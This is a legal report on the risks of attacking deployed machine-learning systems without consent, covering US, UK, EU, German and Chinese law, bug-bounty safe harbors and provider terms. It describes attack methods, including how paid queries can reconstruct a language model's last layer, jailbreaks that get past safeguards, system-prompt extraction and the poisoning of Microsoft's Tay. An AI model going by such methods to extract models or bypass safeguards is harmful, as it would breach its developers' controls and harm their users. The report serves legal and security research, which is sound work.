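# Legal and practical costs of attacking deployed machine-learning systems without the developers' consent

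## Deployed systems, attacks and consent

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data. An attack is a deliberate attempt to make a system misbehave or to extract information its developer meant to keep private, whatever the attacker's motive. Researchers can test attacks on models they have built or downloaded. But many widely used systems run on the computers of companies such as OpenAI and Google, and outsiders can reach them only by accepting the company's terms and sending queries over the internet. Researchers often have to attack such a service to find out whether it withstands an attack, and some do so without the company's consent.

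Attacking a deployed machine-learning system without the developer's consent can expose a researcher to a lawsuit, prosecution or the loss of their account. Asking for permission brings conditions and delay. With or without permission, the developer may change the service before the experiment ends.

### Models and deployed systems

A machine-learning model takes an input, such as an image or a question, and returns an output, such as a label or a paragraph. Companies seldom offer a model on its own. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes the model as one component of a larger system, in which other software prepares the input for the model, examines the output and decides what to do with it. Some inputs never reach a model. For example, a network intrusion detector typically diverts traffic that matches a known attack to a separate process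 that doesn't use machine learning. A deployed system is the model together with the filters, the interface and the other software through which a company offers it to users.

An attacker may have to get past several other checks before reaching a model. Facebook's defence against spam, which Apruzzese and colleagues describe, has four layers. It looks for automated activity, then for fake or compromised accounts, then for abnormal behaviour, and finally applies the models that judge content, which are the ones academic papers typically attack. A blocked spammer usually cannot tell which layer was responsible, and may get different responses to the same post.

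The customer of a commercial system cannot inspect its code or components, but normally controls the input and sees the output. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls this ability query access. An attack by someone who knows little or nothing else about the system is a black-box attack. The information available through query access varies widely. A chatbot returns text. Some endpoints (network addresses at which a provider serves one model) also report log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to possible next words or word fragments. With a spam filter, an outsider may not even learn that the system reacted. The researcher may not know the full input either, because developers often put a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user does not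 normally see, before the user's text.

### Why researchers attack live systems

The simplest reason to attack a deployed system is that outsiders have no other copy to test. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, architecture and training method, and outsiders can check such a model only through the service.

Results on stand-ins may also fail to carry over to deployed systems. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) explain that earlier methods for precisely copying a network's internals did not scale to commercial language models, partly because those models are far larger and partly because the services return answers of limited precision. An attack that defeats a bare model may also fail against the filters around it. Even so, only about a fifth of the papers that Apruzzese and colleagues surveyed included experiments on real systems.

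Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that without independent research nobody knows whether the systems companies deploy are safe. Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) adds that few companies let outside experts test their systems, for fear of exposing flaws. Both advocate legal protection for researchers, but the results of past attacks give their argument some support. After Carlini and colleagues reported their attack, OpenAI and Google changed their services to make the attack harder or more expensive. An earlier attack on Proofpoint, a commercial email filter, led to the first entry for a machine-learning system in the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of software flaws.

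Developers have reasons besides embarrassment to be reluctant to consent to attacks. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) lists competitors and people who manipulate search rankings among those who might profit from copying a model. Queries from someone stealing a model may look much the same to the company monitoring them as queries from a doctoral student doing research.

### Kinds of attack

This report discusses six kinds of attack. The definitions paraphrase those of Vassilev and colleagues in plainer words, and most of the examples come from *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020).

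- Evasion means altering an input so that the model gets it wrong, often in a way a person would not notice. Researchers added noise to abnormal X-rays and a model classified them as normal. Others got the antivirus engine Cylance to accept ransomware as harmless.
- Model extraction means reconstructing a model, or part of it, from its answers to many queries. Vassilev and colleagues report that an exact copy is impossible, so attackers aim for a substitute that performs about as well, or for one part of the original.
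- Training-data extraction means prompting a generative model so that it reproduces material from the data its developer trained it on.
- Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in the training data. If the data came from hospital discharges, the answer discloses something about a patient.
- Poisoning means interfering with training, for example by planting false examples in the data. Users of a live system can do it when the provider retrains the model on what they type.
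- Bypassing a language model's safeguards, or jailbreaking, means writing a prompt that gets the model to produce what its developer set it to refuse.

An attacker can attempt any of these attacks, apart from most poisoning, with only a customer's ability to send inputs and read outputs. The legal questions are awkward because the attacker uses the same access as an ordinary customer and doesn't have to guess a password or break into a server.

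### A running example

Carlini and colleagues used paid queries to reconstruct parts of commercial language models. For under $20, they recovered the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, up to a mathematical transformation that cannot be determined from the models' answers. For under $200, they found the width of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo, and they estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost under $2,000.

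Linear algebra makes this possible. For a prompt *p*, the model computes an internal vector *g(p)* of *h* numbers. Its last layer multiplies that vector by a matrix *W* to give *l* scores, one for each word fragment in the vocabulary. In GPT-4 *l* is about 100,000, whereas *h*, the model's width, was between 4,096 and 8,192 in the openly released LLaMA models. Every list of scores *W·g(p)* therefore lies in a space of only *h* dimensions, and an attacker who collects enough of them can work out *h* and a version of *W*. *Can't Hide Behind the API* reports a different sort of copying, in which researchers bought outputs from OpenAI and Cohere models that turn text into lists of numbers for search, and trained their own models to imitate those models.

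The university group accepts a contract when it opens an account. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement prohibits customers from reverse-engineering the service, which it defines to include "model extraction or stealing attacks". Unless the applicable law overrides that ban, the group breaches the contract as soon as it begins an extraction attack. Whether it also commits a computer crime depends on anti-hacking statutes, chiefly the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in the United States.

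Under the same agreement, OpenAI may suspend a customer who breaks the rules, without warning where reasonably necessary, so the group could lose its account with half the data collected. OpenAI may also update the service, and promises notice only when an update materially reduces what the service can do. If OpenAI changes the model without announcing it or changing the model's name, the group may be fitting one matrix to the answers of two different models. If the work succeeds, publishing the result may bring claims over trade secrets or confidential information, because the company chose to withhold that information.

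The group could ask the developer for consent first. Carlini and colleagues obtained OpenAI's approval before they extracted the last layers, confirmed the results with the company and then deleted the data. But one of them worked at OpenAI and many of the others at Google DeepMind. A university group without such contacts would probably find approval harder to get and might have to accept limits on what it could publish.

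### Testing without consent, under a public policy and under contract

Consent is the developer's agreement to let someone test its system, and having an ordinary account does not amount to consent. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". The company also allows research, model evaluation and benchmarking within limits. The permitted and prohibited activities are hard to tell apart, because a researcher who counts how often a model refuses dangerous requests is running both a benchmark and a safety test.

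A developer can instead consent in advance to testing by anyone who follows published rules. Companies commonly do this through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. In the 2024 rules of its security bounty, OpenAI told testers: "You are authorized to perform testing in compliance with this policy." HackerOne, a firm that hosts such programmes, offers companies standard wording for a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers. Under this wording, researchers act in good faith if they test solely to find or fix flaws, do so in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to make systems safer. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) added a version for AI research, which extends to probing a model's behaviour and bypassing its safeguards. Each company still decides which of its systems the promise covers.

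Those decisions matter to the university group. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty for safety problems. It accepts vulnerabilities that expose the company's proprietary information, which might include a model's hidden width, though the company's contract explicitly forbids extraction. It excludes general jailbreaks. Anthropic's disclosure policy would restrict the group even more. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, Anthropic expects testers to do only what is "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability may exist. A group that wants to measure how much of a model leaks has to do much more than that.

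Testing under contract gives researchers the clearest consent, but it is usually open to the fewest people and somewhat limits their choice of research question. OpenAI selects outside testers through an application process, commissions specific work from them and decides who does what. Some take part for as little as five to ten hours a year. OpenAI also runs private campaigns on single topics, such as biological risks, to which researchers may apply. Its usage policies also allow it to grant individual exceptions, sometimes on written terms, and each exception covers only the approved partner, use and conditions.

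### Where consent, authorization and ethics part ways

Authorization, in law, means permission to access a computer, and liability under anti-hacking statutes depends on it. It can differ from consent to a test, and having both or neither does not settle whether the test is ethical, though people often assume otherwise.

Paying customers are the people who most often have permission to use a system but no consent to attack it. OpenAI's consumer terms, for example, let users access the service but forbid them to reverse-engineer its models, so a subscriber who attempts extraction is allowed on the system but has no consent for the test. Siva Kumar and colleagues analysed this situation before the US Supreme Court had ruled on the CFAA's scope. They found that extraction by queries probably did not violate the statute if it covered only people who get around a technical barrier, but might if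 it also covered people who break a website's terms.

A developer's consent also may not cover every system that a test accesses. OpenAI's safety bounty covers attacks on agents, which are models that act on a user's behalf, including agents that connect to outside tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Such a test may access a computer that belongs to another firm. OpenAI cannot authorize that access, and it requires testers to obey the other firm's terms. Companies that adopt HackerOne's AI safe harbor promise to support researchers if third parties sue over authorized research, but the promise does not prevent such a lawsuit.

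Permitted use can also do harm. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that the public could talk to and that learned from those conversations. Within 24 hours a coordinated group had taught it to post racist messages, and Microsoft withdrew it. Siva Kumar and colleagues think this kind of poisoning probably counts as unlawful damage under the CFAA even where the access was allowed. In membership inference, a developer's consent may settle matters between the developer and the researcher, but the patients whose records were used to train the model have not consented, and a careful researcher has to protect them whatever the contract permits.

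Research can be defensible even when the company has refused consent. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, academics planned to study consumer websites' practices in ways that would break the sites' terms of service. A federal court in Washington, D.C. held in 2020 that this would not be a crime under the CFAA. The sites' owners could still have tried to sue for breach of contract.

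## When querying a system becomes computer crime

Congress passed the first version of the CFAA in 1984 to punish people who broke into government computers or computers that held national security or financial information. In 1996 Congress extended the statute to any "protected computer", a term that includes computers used in interstate or foreign commerce. Courts treat practically every machine connected to the internet as a protected computer, so the servers behind a commercial model qualify.

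The CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, but a person or company harmed by a violation can also sue. Siva Kumar and colleagues single out two provisions that cover the most common attacks on machine-learning systems. Section 1030(a)(2) deals with access to a computer and section 1030(a)(5)(A) with damage to one.

### Access: section 1030(a)(2)

A private plaintiff has to prove five things, which Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, set out for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California:

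- the defendant intentionally accessed a computer;
- the defendant had no authorization, or exceeded it;
- the defendant obtained information by doing so;
- the information came from a protected computer;
- one or more people suffered losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

A prosecutor doesn't need to show a loss. Sending a query is an intentional act, the answer is information, and the provider's server is a protected computer, so a dispute over queries depends almost entirely on whether the access was authorized.

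Unlike someone who logs in with a stolen password, a paying customer is authorized to use the service, so the case against a customer is that they exceeded their authorization. The statute defines this as accessing a computer with authorization and using that access to obtain or alter information that one is "not entitled so to obtain or alter", a definition Mann discusses in *Diverse six-justice majority rejects broad reading of computer-fraud law*.

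For years the federal appeals courts disagreed about what it meant to exceed authorized access. As Siva Kumar and colleagues explain, the First, Fifth, Seventh and Eleventh Circuits read the phrase broadly, to cover anyone who obtained information for an improper purpose, which usually meant in breach of a contract or policy. The Second, Fourth and Ninth Circuits read it narrowly, and required the user to get around a technical barrier to reach information that was off limits to them for any purpose. A researcher who broke a website's terms might therefore have committed a federal crime in Texas, which is in the Fifth Circuit, but not in California, which is in the Ninth. The remaining circuits had not settled the question.

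A first offence under this section is normally a misdemeanour, punishable by up to a year in prison. The maximum rises to five years if the offender acted for financial gain or obtained information worth more than $5,000. Part of a leading company's model could well be worth more than that, even if copying it cost $20.

### Damage: section 1030(a)(5)(A)

The damage provision applies to anyone who knowingly transmits a program, information, code or command and thereby intentionally causes damage, without authorization, to a protected computer. "Authorization" here means permission to cause the damage, so even a customer who is allowed to log in can commit the offence.

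Under the statute, damage means harming the integrity or availability of data, programs, systems or information. Prosecutors have used the provision against denial-of-service attacks, in which someone floods a system until it stops responding, and courts have applied it to bulk emails that disrupted a business. A researcher could therefore get into legal trouble through the volume of queries alone, if the researcher meant to slow the service down. An extraction attack that stays within the provider's rate limits and leaves other customers' service unaffected doesn't obviously cause damage in this sense.

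### Eight attacks in 2020

In 2020 Siva Kumar and colleagues assessed eight kinds of attack under both provisions. They assumed that the attacker was a legitimate customer of a paid image-recognition service and knew nothing about its training data or algorithm. They adapted the contract from Google's API terms, which prohibited reverse engineering, disrupting the service, building databases from its output and creating derivative works. The table gives their conclusions.

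| Attack | Access offence, narrow reading | Access offence, broad reading | Damage offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | No | No | No |
| Model inversion | No | Possible | No |
| Membership inference | No | Possible | No |
| Model extraction | No | Possible | No |
| Reprogramming | No | Yes | Yes |
| Poisoning | No | Possible | Yes |
| Tampering with the supply chain | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| Exploiting ordinary software flaws | Yes | Yes | Yes |

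Evasion carried the least legal risk of the attacks. A researcher who adds noise to an X-ray causes the model to give a wrong answer but doesn't bypass an access barrier, and none of the assumed terms prohibited it. The attack also doesn't delete or corrupt anything on the provider's computers.

Model extraction was not an offence on the narrow reading, because the attacker sends permitted queries and draws inferences from the answers. On the broad reading, the result depended on a contract question, namely whether a court would treat those inferences as reverse engineering the "source code". Siva Kumar and colleagues thought a court was unlikely to base liability on inferences from legitimate answers, but did not rule it out. They reached the same conclusion for membership inference and for model inversion, which works out sensitive features of the training data. In one experiment, researchers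 recovered patients' genetic markers from a model used to personalize medical treatment. A court might regard such work as reverse engineering or as a step towards building a prohibited database.

Reprogramming means using special inputs to make a model do a job its developer didn't build it for. Researchers got an image classifier to count squares, and an attacker might use the same method to make a photo service solve CAPTCHAs. Siva Kumar and colleagues considered reprogramming an interference with the service, and so a breach under the broad reading. They also classed it as damage, because the special inputs were commands that impaired the system's integrity. They said the same of poisoning, where the argument is much stronger because a poisoned model keeps giving bad answers to other people.

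The last two attacks are hacking in the ordinary sense. In one, the attacker tampers with a model's code or build process, or intercepts the model while someone downloads it. In the other, the attacker exploits flaws in the underlying software, such as the numerical library NumPy. Both normally require the attacker to break through a technical barrier.

The conclusion that reprogramming a model to count squares impairs the system's integrity is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that evasion does not. In both cases, the attacker sends an unusual input, the model produces an output its developer didn't want, and the model remains unchanged for the next customer.

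The definition of damage matters for jailbreaking, which the table doesn't include, because a jailbroken chatbot also does a job its developer didn't intend. If reprogramming counts as damage, many jailbreaks may count too. But a jailbreak confined to the researcher's own conversation isn't damage if the term requires a lasting change or a loss of service.

Contracts have also become stricter since 2020. OpenAI's services agreement now mentions model extraction explicitly, so a court would no longer have to extend a clause about source code to cover it. Its usage policies prohibit circumventing safeguards, which could have changed some evasion attacks from "no" to "possible" under the broad reading. But the Supreme Court had already rejected that reading when OpenAI adopted the wording.

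### *Van Buren* and the closed gate

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database as part of an FBI sting. He was allowed to use the database, but only for police work, and a jury convicted him under section 1030(a)(2) of the CFAA. In June 2021 the Supreme Court reversed the conviction by six votes to three. It held that people who have permission to obtain information for some purposes do not violate the CFAA by obtaining it for others, according to the summary in the Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).

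Justice Amy Coney Barrett described the test for authorized access as "a gates-up-or-down inquiry", in a passage quoted in Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA*. A person either can or can't enter a computer system, or a particular area of it. Someone exceeds authorized access by entering an area that is off limits to them, such as a file, folder or database, and their motive doesn't matter.

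In a footnote, the Court expressly declined to decide whether an operator can close a gate only with technical limits or also with contracts and policies. Akin Gump's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law* points out this gap. The effect on the 2020 table depends partly on the answer.

If only a technical barrier can make access unauthorised, the narrow reading applies throughout the country, and none of the six attacks that use ordinary queries or feedback would be an access offence. Siva Kumar and colleagues had predicted that the Court would take the narrow view. They also expected this to improve security, because companies that could no longer rely on their terms of service would have to build better defences.

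If a contract can put part of a computer off limits, customers face more legal risk, though probably not much more. A clause such as "do not extract our models" restricts what customers do with a service they may use, much as Van Buren's police department restricted what its officers did with the database. A company could try rewording the clause as "customers may not access model parameters". But the Supreme Court objected to the government's reading in Van Buren partly because guilt would depend on whether an employer phrased a rule as a limit on use or on access. Allowing contracts to put parts of a computer off limits would bring that problem back.

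The rule of lenity also supports the technical reading, because it requires courts to resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The Ninth Circuit applies the rule to civil suits under the CFAA as well, because the statute's words must mean the same thing in civil and criminal cases.

*Van Buren* did not change liability for damage under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A researcher who poisons a live model faces the same legal risk as in 2020, and so does one who reprograms it, if a court agrees that reprogramming causes damage.

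Safeguards in language models are a hard case even on the technical reading. A jailbreak gets past a filter made of code, but the gates in *Van Buren* guard stored information. A chatbot that is jailbroken into explaining how to make a weapon composes a new answer rather than opening a closed file. The argument for liability is stronger when the safeguard protects something that already exists, such as a secret system prompt or a passage of memorized training data. A developer could argue that the researcher obtained information from an area closed to customers, though the researcher could reply that the service sent the text in answer to a permitted query.

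### Revocation by letter

A company can make the case much simpler by withdrawing its permission. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), Power ran a site that combined people's contacts from several social networks and, as part of a promotion, caused messages to go out to its users' friends through Facebook. Power carried on after Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter, and the Ninth Circuit held that its access after the letter was unauthorized. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that a platform may shut out a third party in this way even if the platform's users have willingly shared their login details.

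The judges also held that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA. But once the operator has explicitly revoked permission, a person can't escape liability through technical tricks or by getting someone else to log in. A research group that receives a letter revoking permission and continues from a colleague's account would have a weak defense. The operator can use the letter to close the whole system, which removes the need to argue about which parts were closed. Even a harmless query could then count as access without authorization.

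Revoking permission may be less effective when anyone could already access the system. LinkedIn sent a cease-and-desist letter to hiQ, a company that was copying public profiles. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit thought the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act probably did not apply to pages that anyone could view without a password. Researchers who test a chatbot that doesn't require an account could make the same argument. It doesn't help researchers who send queries through a password-protected account or with a secret key.

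### Access through an AI agent

In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit applied the access test to an AI agent. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Amazon told Perplexity before and after the launch that it did not permit this. A district judge found that Amazon would probably win under the CFAA and in March ordered Perplexity to stop.

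The appeals court set the order aside. Smith reasoned that access means entering a computer system and that the statute applies to "whoever" does so, which means a person or a company, not a tool like the assistant. On the facts before the court, the user, not Perplexity, entered Amazon's computers, because Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The court therefore did not need to decide whether Amazon's warnings had ended any authorization.

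A person who uses an agent or a script to send queries probably remains responsible for them. Researchers who build an attack tool have a better defence if other people run it on their own computers than if the researchers' servers send the attacks. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reads the Ninth Circuit's decision this way for companies that make agents, and warns that those that do not relay traffic through the user's computer run a greater risk.

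The users' position is less clear. Smith doubted that Congress meant to expose people to prosecution for shopping with the assistant. But in a comment on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue the users instead. The court also left open what would happen if a company had more control over its agent. It ruled only on a temporary order, and it distinguished *Power Ventures* without overruling it, so a warning letter still matters.

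### The $5,000 threshold

A company that wants to sue usually has to show at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Under the statute, loss includes the victim's reasonable costs of responding to the offence, assessing the damage and restoring the system, plus revenue lost because service was interrupted. It doesn't include what the researcher spent on the attack, and it doesn't obviously include the market value of a copied model.

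A large company can reach the $5,000 minimum loss with a day or two of staff time. In the Perplexity case, the district judge accepted that Amazon had spent well over that amount, partly on employees' time building tools to detect and block Comet. The appeals court declined to decide how far the loss provision extends. In *Van Buren*, however, the Supreme Court had remarked that the statute's definitions of damage and loss focus on technological harms, such as corrupted files.

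This disagreement could decide a lawsuit over model extraction. The changes that OpenAI and Google made to their services after Carlini's team reported its attack could easily have cost more than $5,000 in engineers' time. If the cost of new defences counts as loss, almost no attacker would fall below the threshold. But an attack that consists only of paid queries may cause no loss if the company has to show technological harm.

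### The Justice Department's charging policy

Since May 19, 2022, federal prosecutors have followed a more lenient policy than the statute requires. The Department of Justice's *9-48.000*, a section of its manual for prosecutors, bars them from charging someone with exceeding authorized access merely for breaking the terms of a web service open to the public. Code or configuration must normally separate the forbidden area from the rest of the computer, and the defendant must have known the facts that made the access unauthorized. Prosecutors also may not argue that breaking a rule automatically ended the user's permission, but they may treat permission as withdrawn once the user has received and understood an unambiguous cease-and-desist letter.

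Under the same policy, prosecutors should decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant was doing, and meant to do, good-faith security research. The department took its definition of such research from the Register of Copyrights. Like HackerOne's standard wording, the definition covers the purpose of the test, the avoidance of harm and the use of the results. The researcher must be looking solely for a security flaw or vulnerability, or trying to correct one, and the results must mainly serve the security or safety of that type of device or service, or of its users. Looking for flaws in order to extort money from the owner does not qualify.

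A test of how a model behaves may not meet the first part of the definition, which covers testing for security flaws. A researcher who measures whether a hiring model marks down women's applications is looking for discrimination, which is not normally a security flaw. Counting how often a chatbot encourages self-harm is a safety test, and the definition mentions safety only in the part about how results are used. Jailbreaks are a less clear case, because a company may regard its safeguards as security controls. HackerOne asked the department to explain how the policy applies to AI. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, told CyberScoop in 2026 that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" and that the department had not provided further guidance.

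A bias researcher who sends ordinary questions from an ordinary account usually doesn't need the exemption, because the policy already rules out charges of unauthorized access based on terms of service. The definition matters if the company has sent a warning letter or a prosecutor alleges damage. The policy's restrictions on access charges don't apply to damage charges under section 1030(a)(5)(A), so good faith would be the researcher's main protection there.

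Even a researcher who meets the definition cannot enforce the policy in court, because it is only guidance for government lawyers. The policy also does not affect civil suits, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*, so a company can sue over an experiment that prosecutors would decline to prosecute.

### The university group under United States law

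Suppose the university group opens a paid account and begins to reconstruct the last layer of a commercial model. It has permission to send queries and read the scores that come back. It calculates a version of the matrix *W* from answers the company sold to it, without ever opening the file that holds *W*. Under *Van Buren* that is a strong defence to an access claim, even though the contract prohibits extraction. The charging policy supports the same defence because it requires prosecutors to show that the defendant knowingly entered a forbidden area to obtain or alter information stored there. Later misuse of information that the defendant was entitled to obtain is not enough.

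A damage claim would be even weaker, because the model still works as it did before the queries. The company could much more easily sue for breach of contract.

Suppose the company notices the queries and sends a letter telling the group to stop using its systems. If a student then finishes the experiment from a new account, the company can argue that every further query was access without authorization. The model's answers are information, the server is a protected computer, and the cost of staff time spent tracing the group might meet the $5,000 loss threshold. The group could still ask prosecutors to treat the work as good-faith research, since a model that leaks its parameters has a confidentiality flaw, but stopping when the letter arrives would be far safer.

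State law adds some uncertainty. California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act makes it a crime to access a computer knowingly and without permission, and allows civil suits. It defines access to include causing input to a computer's logical, arithmetical or memory functions, which covers every query. In the Perplexity case, the Ninth Circuit accepted that this definition might be broader than the federal one, but decided both claims on the ground that the user was the one who had gained access. The university group is the user, so that reasoning wouldn't help it.

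### The United Kingdom

The UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorized and the person knows it. The prosecution doesn't have to prove damage or a bad motive. Access is unauthorized if the person lacks consent to "access of the kind in question" from someone entitled to control it. A subscriber has consent to chat with a model, but it is debatable whether probing the model for its hidden parameters is access of the same kind. A clear ban in the contract would make it harder for a researcher to deny knowing that the access was unauthorized. A separate offence covers unauthorized acts that impair a computer, including reckless ones, so a reckless poisoning experiment might be easier to prosecute than in the United States, where the damage provision discussed above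 requires intent.

The Act gives researchers no general good-faith defence. In December 2025, Computer Weekly reported, security minister Dan Jarvis said the government was looking at a "statutory defence" for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities. The government's legislative programme, set out in the King's Speech of May 2026, included reform of the Act. In July, the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform in CSR Bill* still described the change as expected in a forthcoming National Security Bill.

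People briefed on the plans described a very narrow defence, according to The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*. It would cover only the scanning of internet-facing systems. Researchers would have to run the tests themselves and stop once they identified a vulnerability, before confirming it was real. They would have to be British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council. Only about 300 people held that accreditation, around 0.4% of the country's cybersecurity workforce.

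Hardly any research on deployed models would qualify. Asking a chatbot thousands of questions about job applicants isn't scanning for vulnerabilities, and an extraction attack has to continue long after the first sign that the model leaks. The Record's sources also said the plans did not address testing by AI agents, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that accredited people must do the work in person. The government said it was still refining its proposal.

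For now, British researchers depend on prosecutors' discretion. One researcher who had entered a criminal's network during an investigation told The Record that a senior police officer said not to worry, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. Researchers and industry groups objected that nobody can get professional insurance based on such an assurance. The American charging policy is at least written down, but researchers can't enforce it either.

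### Belgium and Portugal

Belgium has put a researcher defence into law. Under its cybersecurity act of April 26, 2024, people who look for vulnerabilities without the owner's consent commit no offence if they meet these conditions:

- they act without fraudulent intent or intent to harm;
- they send a short report to the organization responsible and to the national cybersecurity centre within 24 hours of the discovery, and a full one within 72 hours;
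- they do no more than is necessary and proportionate to verify the vulnerability and report it;
- they do not publish it without the centre's agreement.

For some sensitive systems, such as those of the intelligence services, they also need written agreement in advance.

Portugal followed in December 2025, when Decree-Law 125/2025 added an exemption to its cybercrime law. To qualify, researchers must aim only to find vulnerabilities that they did not create and to improve security by disclosing them. They may not seek any financial benefit beyond their normal professional pay. They must report at once to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre, limit themselves to what is necessary, and avoid disrupting the service or altering data. They may not use methods such as denial-of-service attacks, phishing or stealing passwords, and they must delete the data they obtain within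 ten days of the flaw being fixed. The CyberUp Campaign has urged the British government to follow Portugal's example.

Both laws suit someone who finds a security flaw in a website, proves that it exists and reports it. The university group could meet their conditions with a short test showing that a model reveals its width. Recovering the whole last layer would be harder to defend as necessary, unless the group could show that the developer wouldn't otherwise understand how serious the leak was. If the group measured the same leak in several companies' models, it would have to report to each company, and in Belgium it would have to do so within a day of each discovery.

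Tests of behaviour fit these exemptions less well. European Union cybersecurity law, which both countries were implementing, defines a vulnerability as a weakness or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. A jailbreak that makes an agent leak a customer's files would probably meet that definition, but a tendency to give women lower salary estimates probably wouldn't, because it can cause harm without anyone exploiting it. A bias researcher would then have to argue that ordinary queries were lawful without an exemption. A Portuguese exemption also doesn't bind an American prosecutor if the researcher in Lisbon was querying a server in California.

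### Germany

Germany's main computer-crime offence, section 202a of its criminal code, has a limit that resembles the technical reading of *Van Buren*. It punishes people who overcome special protection to gain unauthorized access to data not intended for them. A model's answers to a paying customer are intended for that customer, so an ordinary extraction or bias test seems to fall outside the section. Getting a chatbot to disclose a guarded system prompt is closer to an offence, because the developer did not intend the customer to have it and may have installed a filter to protect it.

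Good intentions don't excuse someone who overcomes a protection. In November 2024 Germany's Justice Ministry proposed an exemption for researchers who act to find a vulnerability, intend to report it to someone who can fix it, and do only what is necessary to establish that it exists. The governing coalition collapsed that month, before parliament passed the proposal. British industry groups nevertheless told The Record that Germany's legal framework was less restrictive than the UK's, which is plausible given how much section 202a requires prosecutors to prove.

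### China

China's rules on security vulnerabilities in network products, which took effect in September 2021, regulate what people do with a vulnerability after they find it. Providers must report a vulnerability to the industry ministry within two days of learning about it. The rules encourage researchers to notify providers, but generally prohibit them from publishing a flaw before a fix is available. Researchers may publish earlier only if they first consult the provider and inform the authorities. They also may not share unpublished details with foreign organizations or individuals other than the product's provider.

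These rules offer no defence to a charge of unauthorized access. A researcher in Beijing who finds a flaw in an American company's model may report it to that company, but could break the rules by sending the details to a co-author in Boston before publication. If someone reports a flaw to a Chinese developer, the ministry will probably learn of it within days.

The Chinese rules cover security flaws in hardware and software, and it is uncertain whether they apply to a model's behaviour. A leak of model parameters fits the description fairly well, but a study of biased or politically slanted answers does not. The reporting duties may therefore not apply to such a study, though other Chinese laws on online content could.

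## Contract, copyright, trade-secret and fraud claims

A company that cannot prove unauthorized access can still sue a researcher for breaking its terms, bypassing technical protections on a copyrighted work or taking a trade secret. Prosecutors can also use the fraud statutes, which cover lying to obtain money or property and don't require unauthorized access.

### Breach of contract

Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) lists what a company must prove to win a contract claim in Massachusetts: the two sides had an agreement, each gave something in return, the company was ready to do its part, the defendant broke the agreement, and the breach harmed the company. Other states have similar rules. A researcher with a paid account can rarely deny having made a contract, but someone who uses a chatbot without logging in has a better defence. Pathway Medical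 argued that a website's terms don't bind visitors who were never asked to accept them.

Whether the researcher broke the contract depends on its wording. The table compares terms that Anthropic, Google and Microsoft published in 2024 and 2025 with two OpenAI documents: the services agreement, which covers access by outside programs, and the *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover ChatGPT. Companies revise these documents often, so researchers should save the version in force when they run an experiment.

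| Provider | Taking the model apart | Getting past safeguards | Building other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No reverse engineering; the services agreement counts model extraction as reverse engineering | No bypassing of rate limits, protective measures or safety mitigations | No use of output to develop models that compete with OpenAI |
| Anthropic | No reverse engineering or duplication of the service | No jailbreaking for harmful output without prior authorization | No training of competing models; no training of any model on prompts and results without prior authorization |
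| Google | No extraction or replication of any component, including a model's weights | No jailbreaking or adversarial prompting outside Google's own safety and bug-testing programmes | No development of models that compete with its Gemini services |
| Microsoft | No attempts to discover underlying components, such as a model's weights | No circumvention of restrictions on use, for example by jailbreaking | No use of its AI services, or data from them, to create or improve any other AI service |

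Extraction attacks and most jailbreaks would probably break all four companies' terms. The clauses on building other models vary more. The researchers who trained imitations of OpenAI's and Cohere's search models could argue that an academic copy doesn't compete with anyone's product. That argument would be weaker against Microsoft, whose clause isn't limited to competing models.

Whether a study breaches a contract can also depend on how the researcher collects data. OpenAI's consumer terms forbid users to extract output "automatically or programmatically", so a bias study that runs a script on the ChatGPT website breaks the contract even if every question is harmless. The same study might comply with the services agreement, which lets customers send queries from their own programs.

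Damages for breach of contract are meant to put the company where it would have been if the customer had kept to the contract. Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler (2025) observe in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* that these damages are typically zero or close to it when a researcher breaks a website's terms without seriously damaging the site. A company that was paid for the researcher's queries would struggle to show a loss.

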